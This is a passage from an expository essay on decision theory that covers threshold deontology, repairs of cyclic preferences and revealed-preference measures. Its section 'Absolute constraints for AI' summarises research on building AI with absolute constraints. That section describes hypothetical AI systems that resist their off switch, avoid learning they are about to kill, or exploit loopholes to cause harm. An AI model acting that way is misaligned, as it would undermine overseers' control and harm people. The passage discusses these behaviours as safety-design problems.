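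But the ten people below the second skier might reasonably ask why their lives are worth 10 when the first ten were worth 90. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that a defender of bounded values has to answer such questions, and suggests that the value of doing good depends on whether you wrong anyone in the process. If you make a whole society happy by torturing a child, that happiness may count for little or nothing. This could explain why good done by wrongful means counts for less, but it is harder to see why saving ten people should count for less because you have already saved ten others.

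Someone who takes this approach must also accept trade-offs below the limit and choose the numbers carefully. With the scores for headaches above, a 49% chance of a death counts as a loss of 0.98, which is less than the loss from one headache. The scores therefore imply that you should accept that chance of a death to spare one person a headache. Avoiding this result requires scores on which all possible headaches together count for a tiny fraction of a death.

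Another strategy is to ignore very small risks. Ruth could then drive to the pharmacy and still refuse to trade a death for any number of headaches. However, whether a risk is small can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022), two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and each ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians, so he is not permitted to test it. Doris's would be equally likely to hit either of two buildings, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101. Each possibility has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and goes ahead.

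Martin Smith would decide which risks to ignore by asking how much explanation an outcome would need. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car killed someone on a short trip, we would look for a cause, such as sudden brake failure, so we could ignore that risk. Dividing an outcome into more specific ones doesn't make it harder to explain, so Doris would gain nothing from having two buildings. A drawback is that some extremely unlikely outcomes still count. If you took a pill at random from a huge pile containing one poisoned pill, picking that one would need no special explanation. So you couldn't give your friend a painkiller from the pile, even if the drive to the pharmacy were just as likely to kill someone.

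### Rules that give way

All these difficulties come from insisting that no benefit could justify a violation. On a moderate view, also called threshold deontology, you may break a rule when enough is at stake. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that deliberately killing an innocent person is wrong unless it is the only way to prevent some very large evil, such as fifty deaths.

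Ordinary numbers can represent this. If each death you fail to prevent has a disutility of 1 and each death of an innocent person you kill has a disutility of 50, you should kill one innocent person to save 51 others, but not to save 49. As with Abe's promise, each agent needs a separate ranking.

Giving a rule finite weight also solves the problem of risk. Huemer points out that a chance of breaking the rule can then have a proportional share of that weight. If killing an innocent person counts as much as 50 deaths, a 4% chance that a skier is innocent counts as much as two, and shooting him saves ten people. Shooting both skiers counts as much as four deaths and saves twenty people. Because the harms and the benefits both add up, two acts that are each worth doing are also worth doing together.

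Someone still has to choose the number and justify fifty deaths rather than forty or five hundred. Different rules also need different numbers, since most people would tell a lie to save a few lives but would not commit murder to do so. Cook thinks we can avoid arbitrary thresholds by consulting people's moral intuitions democratically. This would give us a number, but absolutists would presumably disagree with it, and a survey can't show that they are mistaken.

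The utility function is also stricter than many moderate views, which permit killing to prevent a large enough disaster but don't require it. Maximising expected utility requires killing as soon as more than fifty lives are at stake.

Saul Smilansky argues that a moderate view isn't really deontology, because it mixes duties with a concern for consequences. Cook replies that if the thresholds are high enough, moderates and absolutists will agree about nearly every real decision. If so, ordinary cases give us little reason to prefer the absolute version, and Huemer doubts that there is any evidence for it.

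### Absolute constraints for AI

People who design AI systems also have to decide which rules should be absolute. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models combines firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases with priorities that Claude should weigh in the rest. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, makes a case for training AI systems with absolute constraints, even if absolutism is false as a moral theory, and gives four reasons:

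- If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, a fault in its goals is a much likelier explanation than that we would want it to. A ban on such acts would therefore hardly ever block anything we want.
- An AI that maximises well-being might replace humans with beings who need fewer resources to be happy. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are more valuable, but a false belief would affect its other beliefs and might cause harm elsewhere. A duty not to replace us would not require any false belief.
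- Some AI systems learn by trying things out, and there are some things they must not try even once.
- An AI could prefer to keep running but have a duty not to interfere with its off switch. Its designers would then not have to make it exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch, which has proved very difficult.

Barrington's AI would first compare acts by the expected weight of the duties they violate, rounded to the nearest multiple of some number, and then break ties by expected value. If one killing has a weight of 1 and we round to the nearest tenth, a 4% risk of killing someone rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. Because the AI rounds the expected weight rather than the probability, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people still counts as a thousand killings. Boris and Doris would also get the same answer, since each test has an expected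 toll of 0.4 civilians.

The two-skier problem recurs, however, because two risks of 0.04 each round to 0 but add up to 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the AI has already taken some risks. But then what the AI is allowed to do depends on what it did before, as it did for Huemer's jurors.

Rounding also prevents the AI from maximising expected utility. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded, and he has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives:

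| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If a 1% risk is treated as zero and enough lives are at stake, Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if he knew that the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid it, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which if you ought to choose an option whether or not some event beyond your influence occurs, you ought to choose it when you don't know whether the event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists this principle, a close relative of independence, among the axioms of expected utility.

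Barrington replies that the usual arguments for such axioms show only that violating them leads to worse outcomes, and an absolutist doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone. That is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but Ronnie's rules also give him an awkward reason not to look in the cylinder, because if he looked he would never pull the trigger. An AI with the same rules could have a reason not to find out whether it is about to kill someone.

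To train such an AI, developers could penalise it for taking a risk even when nothing goes wrong. For example, they would penalise it for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovers. Alternatively, one part of the system could propose actions and another could veto those that are too risky. Barrington argues that neither kind of system would learn to drop its constraints, since training would never reward it for doing so.

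This assumes that the training penalises the right acts. As Barrington acknowledges, the AI would have an incentive to look for loopholes. An AI forbidden to kill people, for example, might make them so miserable that they kill themselves. The AI would also have to learn how likely various harms are before it could recognise which risks are too high.

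## Methods for repairing inconsistent comparisons into one ranking

People sometimes need a single ranking even though their comparisons don't form one, for example when they have to tell someone else how to choose for them. They can fill gaps just by making new judgments, but to remove a cycle they must overturn at least one comparison, and different methods overturn different ones.

### Adding judgments

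In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that we can always fill the gaps in a transitive set of comparisons without changing the existing comparisons. Andrikopoulos (2017) sketches the proof in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*. If the agent doesn't compare two options, x and y, we can put x above y. To keep the comparisons transitive, we also have to put everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as.

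This can't contradict an earlier judgment. If something below y were already at least as good as something above x, transitivity would have made y at least as good as x, and the pair would not have been a gap. With finitely many options, we repeat the step until no gaps remain. With infinitely many, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that a complete ranking exists but gives no method for finding one.

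Ruth had no preference between helping her neighbour and having dinner, whether at the good table or the noisy one. Hospital still comes first and Home last, so she can complete her ranking in five ways. Neighbour can go above both tables, below both, between them, or level with either one. The five rankings all agree only on the comparisons Ruth had already made, so her existing judgments give her no reason to choose one ranking over another.

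Szpilrajn's theorem assumes the comparisons are already transitive. Petersen's rule for choosing between plans needed a weaker condition, that no chain of "at least as good" contains a strict preference and returns to its start. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that we can extend a set of comparisons to a full ranking, keeping every tie and strict preference, if and only if the set meets this condition. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) also states and uses this result.

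Such a chain rules out a utility function for the same reason as a cycle of strict preferences does. If there is no such chain and the number of options is finite, we can build a ranking. Any chain that returns to its start then consists entirely of ties, so we merge its options into one. After merging, no chain returns to its start, so at least one option has nothing above it. We place that option next in the ranking, starting from the top, then remove it and repeat. A computer can do this quickly even for millions of comparisons.

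The three cups of coffee can pass or fail this test. You prefer three lumps of sugar to one, but you can't taste a difference of one lump:

- If you simply don't compare cups that differ by one lump, your only comparison is three lumps over one. This passes, and two lumps can go anywhere in the ranking.
- If you judge such cups to be equally good, a chain runs from one lump to two to three and back to one, with a strict preference at the last step. This fails.

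Whether your preferences need correcting or only completing depends on whether "I can't taste the difference" means that you rank the two options equally or that you haven't ranked them against each other.

When some comparisons are missing, checking three options at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose Ruth prefers dinner to helping her neighbour, helping her neighbour to a film, and a walk to dinner, and finds the film and the walk equally good. Any three of these options pass the test, but all four together fail because her preferences form a cycle from dinner to helping her neighbour to the film to the walk and back to dinner. Andrikopoulos gives an example with the same structure.

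### Overturning as little as possible

Ruth could break the cycle she had when she was ill by giving up any one of her three preferences. To choose between them, we could ask how strong each one is. Suppose she would pay £3 to have Dinner instead of Neighbour, £2 to have Neighbour instead of Home, and £1 to have Home instead of Dinner. We can then look for the ranking that overturns the smallest total:

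| Ranking | Preferences overturned | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner, Neighbour, Home | Home over Dinner | £1 |
| Home, Dinner, Neighbour | Neighbour over Home | £2 |
| Neighbour, Home, Dinner | Dinner over Neighbour | £3 |
| Dinner, Home, Neighbour | Neighbour over Home, Home over Dinner | £3 |
| Neighbour, Dinner, Home | Dinner over Neighbour, Home over Dinner | £4 |
| Home, Neighbour, Dinner | Dinner over Neighbour, Neighbour over Home | £5 |

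The smallest repair drops her weakest preference and ranks the options Dinner, Neighbour, Home. Computer scientists draw each comparison as an arrow. A *minimum feedback arc set* is a set of arrows with the least total strength that can be reversed to give a consistent ranking.

The weights could also be counts rather than amounts of money, such as how often an agent chose one option over another or how many people prefer it. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed combining several rankings by picking the one that disagrees with them on the fewest pairs in total. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) explains why this is the same problem. If seven of ten people prefer A to B, a combined ranking that puts A above B disagrees with three of them, while one that puts B above A disagrees with seven. Overturning the majority therefore adds four disagreements,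 which is exactly the majority's margin.

Kemeny's rule doesn't give a single best repair when all the margins are equal. Ruth's three considerations (her promise, her neighbour's needs and her health) each gave a different order, and they split two to one on every pair of options, so those three orders are tied for best. Similarly, if we give equal weight to the ten judgments about pain that ran from a year of agony to a mild ache, there are ten equally good repairs, one for each judgment we could give up.

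### Why the best repair is hard to find

Three options can be ranked in only six ways, but ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways and twenty in more than two quintillion. Working out the best order for every set of options, starting with the smallest sets, is faster than trying every ranking. Twenty options have about a million sets. But the number of sets doubles with each new option, so this method becomes infeasible at around a hundred options.

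No fast method can find the smallest repair in every case unless P = NP. Richard Karp included the minimum feedback arc set problem in his 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems, and Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a ranking by Kemeny's rule is NP-hard.

Finding a best compromise between two rankings is easy, because either ranking already is one. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard with four rankings, and asked about three. Peters showed in July 2026 that it is also hard with three, using a proof that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found in about four hours. So someone who ranks options by just three considerations can face a hard problem when combining them, even if each ranking is consistent.

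The proof turns a known hard problem into a ranking problem. The known problem is to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes a block of options with two possible orders, one for each group, that disagree equally with the given comparisons. Each link becomes a pair of extra options that add slightly less disagreement when the link's two ends are in different groups. The ranking with the least disagreement therefore gives the best division of the network. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) proves that it is also hard to determine which option comes first in the best ranking, or which of two options comes higher, even if the three rankings never all agree on the order of any two options.

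*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) cites a 2011 result that, for comparisons in general, no fast method can guarantee a repair that removes at most twice as many comparisons as necessary, or any other fixed multiple. The result assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain puzzles are to solve even approximately. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*, so the limit now depends only on P not being equal to NP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a direct proof of the same limit for the related problem of breaking every cycle by removing the fewest options rather than the fewest comparisons.

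These limits apply only when some pairs have no comparison. If the agent has compared every pair, simple methods do well. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra studied ranking options by their total wins. When the weights for and against each pair add up to 1, the comparisons this ranking overrides have a total weight at most five times the minimum possible, and in some cases nearly five times. *How to Rank with Few Errors*, by Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, gives a method that can get as close to that minimum as we like, though it takes longer the closer we want to get. So missing comparisons, though harmless on their own, make cycles much harder to repair.

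### Scores with a cyclic remainder

Instead of choosing which comparisons to overturn, we can give each option a score and make the differences between scores match the stated margins as closely as possible. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method of this kind, now known as HodgeRank. It minimises the sum of the squared errors. For Ruth's preferences when she was ill, with D, N and H as the scores of Dinner, Neighbour and Home, that sum is

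(D − N − 3)² + (N − H − 2)² + (H − D − 1)².

When every pair has a margin and all pairs count equally, each option's score is the sum of its margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options. Dinner wins by 3 and loses by 1, so its score is 2/3. Neighbour wins by 2 and loses by 3, and Home wins by 1 and loses by 2, so they tie for second at −1/3.

| | Stated margin | Difference in scores | Left over |
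|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner over Neighbour | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Neighbour over Home | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Home over Dinner | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The leftover part is a pure cycle, in which each option beats the next by £2. We can understand it as a money pump, since a trader who took Ruth once around her cycle would collect £3 + £2 + £1 = £6. No scores can account for any of that £6, because differences in scores always add up to zero around a loop. Least squares spreads it evenly, at £2 per comparison.

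Jiang and colleagues measure how far to trust the scores by the cyclic share of the squared margins, which here is 12/14, or about 86%. When the cyclic part is this large, they see no reason to think the ranking is more informative about the data than the cycle is. They also point out that a cycle need not be an error, since it can arise when someone judges by several criteria.

For the same three preferences, dropping the weakest gives the order Dinner, Neighbour, Home, while least squares puts Neighbour and Home level. If Ruth would pay only £1.90 to have Neighbour instead of Home, least squares puts Home slightly above Neighbour, reversing a preference that the other method keeps. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sizes of the errors instead of their squares, but this doesn't select a single ranking for the original preferences, because all six orders do equally well, with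 a total error of 6.

*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* subtracts as much as it can from the margins around each cycle of preferences without making any margin negative. In Ruth's case, it takes £1 off all three margins. This leaves Dinner ahead of Neighbour by £2, Neighbour ahead of Home by £1, and no margin between Home and Dinner, so the order is again Dinner, Neighbour, Home.

Least squares can reverse a preference even when there is no cycle. Suppose that Ruth has recovered and would pay £1 to have Dinner instead of Neighbour, £5 to have Neighbour instead of Home, and £1 to have Dinner instead of Home. Her order is Dinner, Neighbour, Home, and Kemeny's rule keeps it. But the least-squares scores are 2/3 for Dinner, 4/3 for Neighbour and −2 for Home, so Neighbour comes first.

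Ruth's order of preference contains no cycle, but the amounts of money are inconsistent. She would pay £5 to move from Home to Neighbour and another £1 to move on to Dinner, then return to Home in exchange for just over £1. A trader could make almost £5 each time she completed this circuit. Least squares is meant to repair this inconsistency, which is sensible only if the amounts are meaningful and not just the order.

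It also makes the order depend on which options we include. If we leave out Home, Dinner beats Neighbour by £1 and comes first, although Neighbour came first when Home was included. Kemeny's rule never reorders the remaining options when we remove the one it ranked last, but it can when we remove one from the middle. In the example where Ruth was ill, removing Neighbour would leave only her preference for Home over Dinner, so those two would change places.

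When the data consist of complete rankings, there is a limit to how far Kemeny's rule and the least-squares method can disagree. Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin proved in 2000 that the option Kemeny's rule puts first has a higher least-squares score than the one it puts last, and that Kemeny's rule ranks the option with the highest least-squares score above the one with the lowest. They also proved that there are no other constraints, so the two rankings can look quite different when there are many options.

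The ranking can also depend on how we measure the strength of a preference. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films using Netflix ratings. When they measured strength by the average difference in stars, *Witness* came just ahead of *October Sky*, and the cyclic part made up 77% of the squared margins. When they used the share of viewers who preferred each film, the two changed places, and the cyclic part was 30%. They concluded that the order of these two films shouldn't be trusted, because in two loops of three films the cyclic part was larger than the difference between the films' scores. By contrast, exchange rates among seven currencies had no cyclic part beyond rounding error, so nobody could have made money by trading the currencies in a circle.

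Some of a ranking can be reliable even when the comparisons have a large cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues imagine asking gourmets to compare hamburgers, hot dogs, pizza, caviar, foie gras and truffles. The gourmets' preferences might be cyclic within the first three foods and within the last three, but nearly all of them would prefer any of the last three to any of the first three. We could then trust the ranking of the two groups but not the order within each.

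### Choices from budgets

Economists can infer how shoppers compare goods from what they buy. If Ruth buys one basket of fruit when she could have afforded another, she reveals that the one she bought is at least as good to her. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals a strict preference, assuming she always wants a little more of something, because she could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the money left over on more fruit.

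The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, applies Suzumura's condition to these comparisons. It rules out any chain of revealed preferences that contains a strict one and returns to its start. By Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, as Andrews states it, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function makes every purchase the best one the shopper could afford. If any such function exists, so does one that is continuous, increases with more of any good, and is concave, so that further equal additions to a basket never add more utility than earlier ones. A finite record of purchases therefore can't show that a shopper's preferences lack these properties.

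Suppose Ruth has £10 to spend on fruit each day:

| | Apples, per kilo | Oranges, per kilo | Ruth buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 kg of apples, 4 kg of oranges | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 kg of apples, 2 kg of oranges | £8 |

On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £8. She has therefore revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, which violates GARP.

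Afriat's theorem also gives a direct way to look for a utility function. For each purchase t, we need a utility u_t and a positive number λ_t, which we can think of as the value of an extra pound that day. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

For Ruth, this requires u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − 2λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − 2λ_Tue. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no solution exists.

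Ruth always buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive. Her choices may make sense if she takes a high price as a sign of quality, but then oranges at Monday's price are a different good from oranges at Tuesday's price. As with the guest who left the last apple, the result of the test depends on how we describe the options.

### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

GARP only tells us whether purchases are consistent. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how far they fall short, the *critical cost efficiency index*. It ignores a revealed preference unless the rejected basket was cheap enough. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a purchase as revealing a preference only if the other basket cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of such values, since there may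 not be a largest one.)

At e = 0.9, each of Ruth's £10 purchases still counts as preferred to any basket that cost up to £9, so both of her comparisons remain and they still conflict. Below 0.8, neither comparison counts, so her index is 0.8. Consistent purchases always score 1. Unlike the other methods, the index doesn't choose a ranking of the baskets for her.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) calls Afriat's index by far the most widely used measure of how rational a set of purchases is. Economists have applied it to people and to language models, and many interpret an index of 0.8 to mean that the shopper wasted 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that calling this waste only makes sense if the shopper could have achieved the same goal with less money. That goal can't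 be utility, since no utility function fits the purchases.

An index of 0.8 doesn't always mean that someone could have bought the same baskets for 20% less. Ruth could have, because buying each basket on the other day would have cost her £16 instead of £20. But in an example from Echenique, scaled up to budgets of £10, the first basket would have cost £8 at the time of the second purchase, and the second would have cost £5 at the time of the first. The index is again 0.8, because ignoring the £8 comparison is enough to break the cycle, but swapping the days would have reduced the total from £20 to £13, a saving of 35%.

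*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* defends a more careful interpretation, which Echenique accepts. An index of 0.8 means that, according to some utility function, the shopper could never have done better while spending less than 80% of what they spent. No utility function supports a higher percentage for all the purchases at once.

The *money pump index*, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much a trader could take from the shopper. If Monday's and Tuesday's prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each of Ruth's baskets for £8 on the day she didn't want it and sell it to her for £10 on the day she did. The trader would make £4 from her £20 of spending, so her index is 20%. The index for Echenique's shopper is 35%.

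The two indices also differ in borderline cases. Suppose that on Tuesday Ruth has £11 and buys 4 kg of apples and 3 kg of oranges. This basket would have cost exactly £10 on Monday, so she could just have afforded it. Monday's basket would have cost only £8 on Tuesday, so her choices violate GARP. But if we lower e slightly below 1, Monday's comparison no longer counts and the conflict disappears, so the cost efficiency index is 1, the same as for perfectly consistent choices. The money pump index does detect the violation, and is £3 out of £21, or about 14%. However, if she had bought a few grams more fruit on Tuesday, she could not have afforded that basket on Monday, and the money pump index would drop from 14% to zero. For testing and training language models, Andrews chooses the cost efficiency index because it changes smoothly, and proves that such exact ties almost never occur if we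 draw the prices at random from a continuous range.

Echenique's other objection is that the cost efficiency index can give the same score to people who differ greatly in how consistent they are. In one of his examples, two shoppers each have two sets of tastes. With one set, they spend 10% of their money on apples and 90% on oranges, and with the other they do the reverse. One shopper switches to the second set only once in ten purchases, while the other alternates with every purchase. At the prices Echenique chooses, both score 0.8, although a single utility function explains nine of the first shopper's ten purchases and only half of the second's. In another example, a shopper whose two sets of tastes are further apart gets the higher score. Echenique notes that the money pump index has this kind of problem too.

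## Several utility functions, and which preferences are the agent's own

Echenique's shoppers looked inconsistent because each switched between two sets of tastes. This suggests that we can also deal with inconsistent preferences by looking for several rankings that together explain all the comparisons, instead of overturning some comparisons to get one ranking.

### Majorities within one person

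Ruth's cycle could arise if she ranked her options separately by her promises, her neighbour's needs and her health, then followed the majority of those rankings for each pair of options. Three voters who rank three candidates ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same kind of cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses this example to show why it is hard to define what a group wants. The cycle is called Condorcet's paradox, after Nicolas de Condorcet, who argued for voting by pairwise majorities in a 1785 essay, according to the encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory*. Chawla and colleagues trace the paradox to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. They explain cycles in language models' answers similarly, as the result of mixing consistent rankings.

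In the early 1950s the mathematician Kenneth May tested whether individual people really choose by a majority of their criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z and z over x, as they would if they always took the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. If all 62 had answered at random, about a quarter would also have produced cycles, so the percentage alone is little evidence that students followed this rule. But half of those random cycles would have run in the opposite direction, whereas all 17 ran in the direction the rule produces.

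May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. That seems too strong, since the students in May's experiment compared potential partners designed to produce a cycle, and most still ranked them consistently. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports a later experiment in which people chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Overall, four transitive models fitted their choices better than four models that allow intransitive preferences.

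### Arrow's theorem for criteria

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better than majority voting. For someone who judges options by several criteria, his conditions are:

- The method produces a ranking, whatever order each criterion gives.
- If every criterion puts one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
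- No single criterion always gets its way when it prefers one option to another.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all four if there are at least three options and finitely many criteria. The proof is short when there are two criteria and no ties on either. Suppose Ruth judges flats by how close they are to the hospital and how quiet they are. Flat A is closer than flat B, but B is quieter. Suppose her combined ranking ranks A at least as high as B.

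1. Add a flat C that is further away than B, noisier than B and quieter than A. B beats C on both criteria, so B ranks above C, and therefore A does too.
2. A beats C only on closeness. By the third condition, A must rank above C whenever A is closer and C is quieter, whatever the other flats are like.
3. Repeating this with the flats in other positions extends the result to every pair, so closeness always decides.

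If her ranking had put B above A, the same argument would show that quietness always decides.

Each method discussed so far violates one of the conditions. Majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Kemeny's rule and least squares always produce one, but the order of two options can depend on a third. Lexical priority satisfies the first three conditions but fails the last, because its first criterion determines the order of any two options it doesn't rank equally.

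The theorem assumes that each criterion supplies only an order. The difficulty disappears if we also know how strongly each criterion favours one option over another, on a scale that all the criteria share. We can then add up the scores. Here are scores that match the orders ABC, BCA and CAB:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second criterion | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Third criterion | 2 | 0 | 3 |
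| Total | 12 | 13 | 5 |

The totals rank the options B, A, C, and the order of any two depends only on their own scores. But if we multiply the third criterion's scores by ten, the totals for A, B and C become 30, 13 and 32, and C comes first. So besides measuring strength within each criterion, we need to know how much a point on one criterion is worth in points on another.

Ruth may be able to find an exchange rate between quiet and distance from the hospital by asking herself how much further away she would live for a quieter flat. Other values may have no such exchange rate, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions leave out this possibility. Ruth's preferences would then have a gap, which a set of utility functions can represent.

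### Enough rankings explain anything

An agent might use different rankings for different menus instead of combining them into one. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, discuss someone who does the most moral thing available unless it costs too much, in which case they do what suits them best. Suppose this person is willing to give £100 to charity but not everything they own. If they can give £10 or £100, they give £100. If they can also give everything, the most moral option costs too much, so they do what suits them best and give £10. No single ranking fits both choices, but a moral ranking fits the first and a selfish ranking fits the second.

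Under a similar rule, a person does the most moral thing if at least one option is moral enough, and otherwise does what is most convenient. This rule needs only one ranking, which lists the options that are moral enough from most to least moral, then the rest from most to least convenient. Both rules require people to be moral, with an exception for self-interest. But the first rule's exception depends on how much the person would give up by choosing the most moral option, so an option they will never take can still change what they do.

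Kalai and colleagues prove that n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices from n options. Let b be an option the agent does not choose from the full menu. For each other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and b second. When the agent picks something other than b, the ranking that puts that option first explains the choice. When the agent picks b, at least one option is missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing option first explains the choice, because b comes next.

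Ruth's original four options make 11 menus of two or more, and there are 20,736 ways to choose one option from each. Only 24 of these fit a single ranking, but each can be explained by some set of three rankings. We learn very little from such an explanation, because each ranking just puts a different choice at the top and we can't predict which ranking the agent will use next.

An explanation with few rankings is more impressive, because as the number of options n grows, the share of choice patterns that can be explained by fewer than n − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. But the number of rankings is a poor measure of how simple an agent is. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale follows a simple rule, yet with 10,000 candidates, explaining the voter's choices takes more than 9,400 rankings.

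Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude and say that how easily we can tell when each ranking applies also matters. In a well-known example, a diner prefers chicken to steak but orders steak if frog's legs are on the menu, perhaps because they suggest a good kitchen. Two rankings explain this well because the presence of frog's legs on the menu determines which one applies. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* instead restricts how an agent may combine several utility functions. Under one further assumption, it finds that an agent generally needs at most five of them for each "mistake" in its choices.

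### Criteria in a fixed order

Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, study agents that narrow every menu of options by applying the same criteria in the same order until only one option is left. For example, a university hiring panel might first reject everyone who works in certain fields and then choose among the rest by their publications.

Two criteria can produce the cycle Ruth had when she was ill. Suppose her first criterion is that a neighbour's need comes before her own comfort, so she rules out Home whenever Neighbour is available. Her second ranks Home above Dinner and Dinner above Neighbour. When she has only two options, she chooses Dinner over Neighbour, Neighbour over Home, and Home over Dinner. When she has all three, she first rules out Home and then chooses Dinner.

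If she applied her rule about promises first, she would rule out Neighbour and end up at home. If she applied her rule about illness first, she would rule out Dinner and end up carrying the wardrobe. So we can tell which rule comes first from her choice among all three options, though not from her three pairwise choices.

Unlike the explanation with n − 1 rankings, this one could turn out to be wrong. Manzini and Mariotti prove that an agent's choices fit two criteria in a fixed order if and only if they meet two conditions:

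- If the agent picks an option from each of two menus, it also picks that option when we combine the menus.
- If the agent picks x over y when there is nothing else, and also picks x from a larger menu that contains y, it doesn't pick y from any menu in between.

The charitable giver violates the first condition by choosing £100 over £10 and £100 over giving everything, but £10 when all three are available. Manzini and Mariotti prove that no sequence of criteria, however long, produces this pattern. They also show that when a sequence of criteria fits an agent's choices and no single ranking does, some of the agent's pairwise choices form a cycle, which the giver's pairwise choices do not.

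### Looking for preferences beneath the mistakes

These models describe how an inconsistent agent chooses, but a doctor or a government acting on someone's behalf also needs to know what that person wants. Many economists assume that people have consistent preferences underneath and that mistakes keep them from acting on them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, review several versions:

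- Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
- Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices that people made when their thinking was impaired. They then keep only the preferences that don't depend on how someone presented the options, which can leave gaps.
- Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor treating an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers about risky treatments. They fit a model in which the patient misjudges probabilities and gives extra weight to losses. They then remove both distortions and choose by the expected utility that remains.

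Infante and colleagues accept that purification makes sense when there is an independent standard. If two companies sell the same electricity and someone chooses the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, that is a mistake. Usually there is no such standard, and we can't tell from an inconsistency which valuation is wrong. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12.

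Their main objection concerns a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Someone with Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control might still find that the reasons for cake and the reasons for fruit don't settle which is better. He could still feel drawn to the item at the front, and taking it would break no principle of sound reasoning. Removing all of Joe's mistakes could therefore leave him just as dependent on the display. If rationality required a ranking of cake and fruit, Joe's perfect counterpart would have to make one up, and that wouldn't be evidence that Joe already had one.

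This objection works because Joe may have a gap. Someone with cyclic preferences does have a judgment to correct, but it may still be unclear whether they already had the corrected preference. Savage himself made the Allais choices when he first saw the gambles. He changed his mind after rewriting them as a lottery with 100 tickets, and he thought people in his position must decide by reflection whether to trust the theory or their first impression. He may have improved his preferences, but it would be odd to say he had held the new ones from the start.

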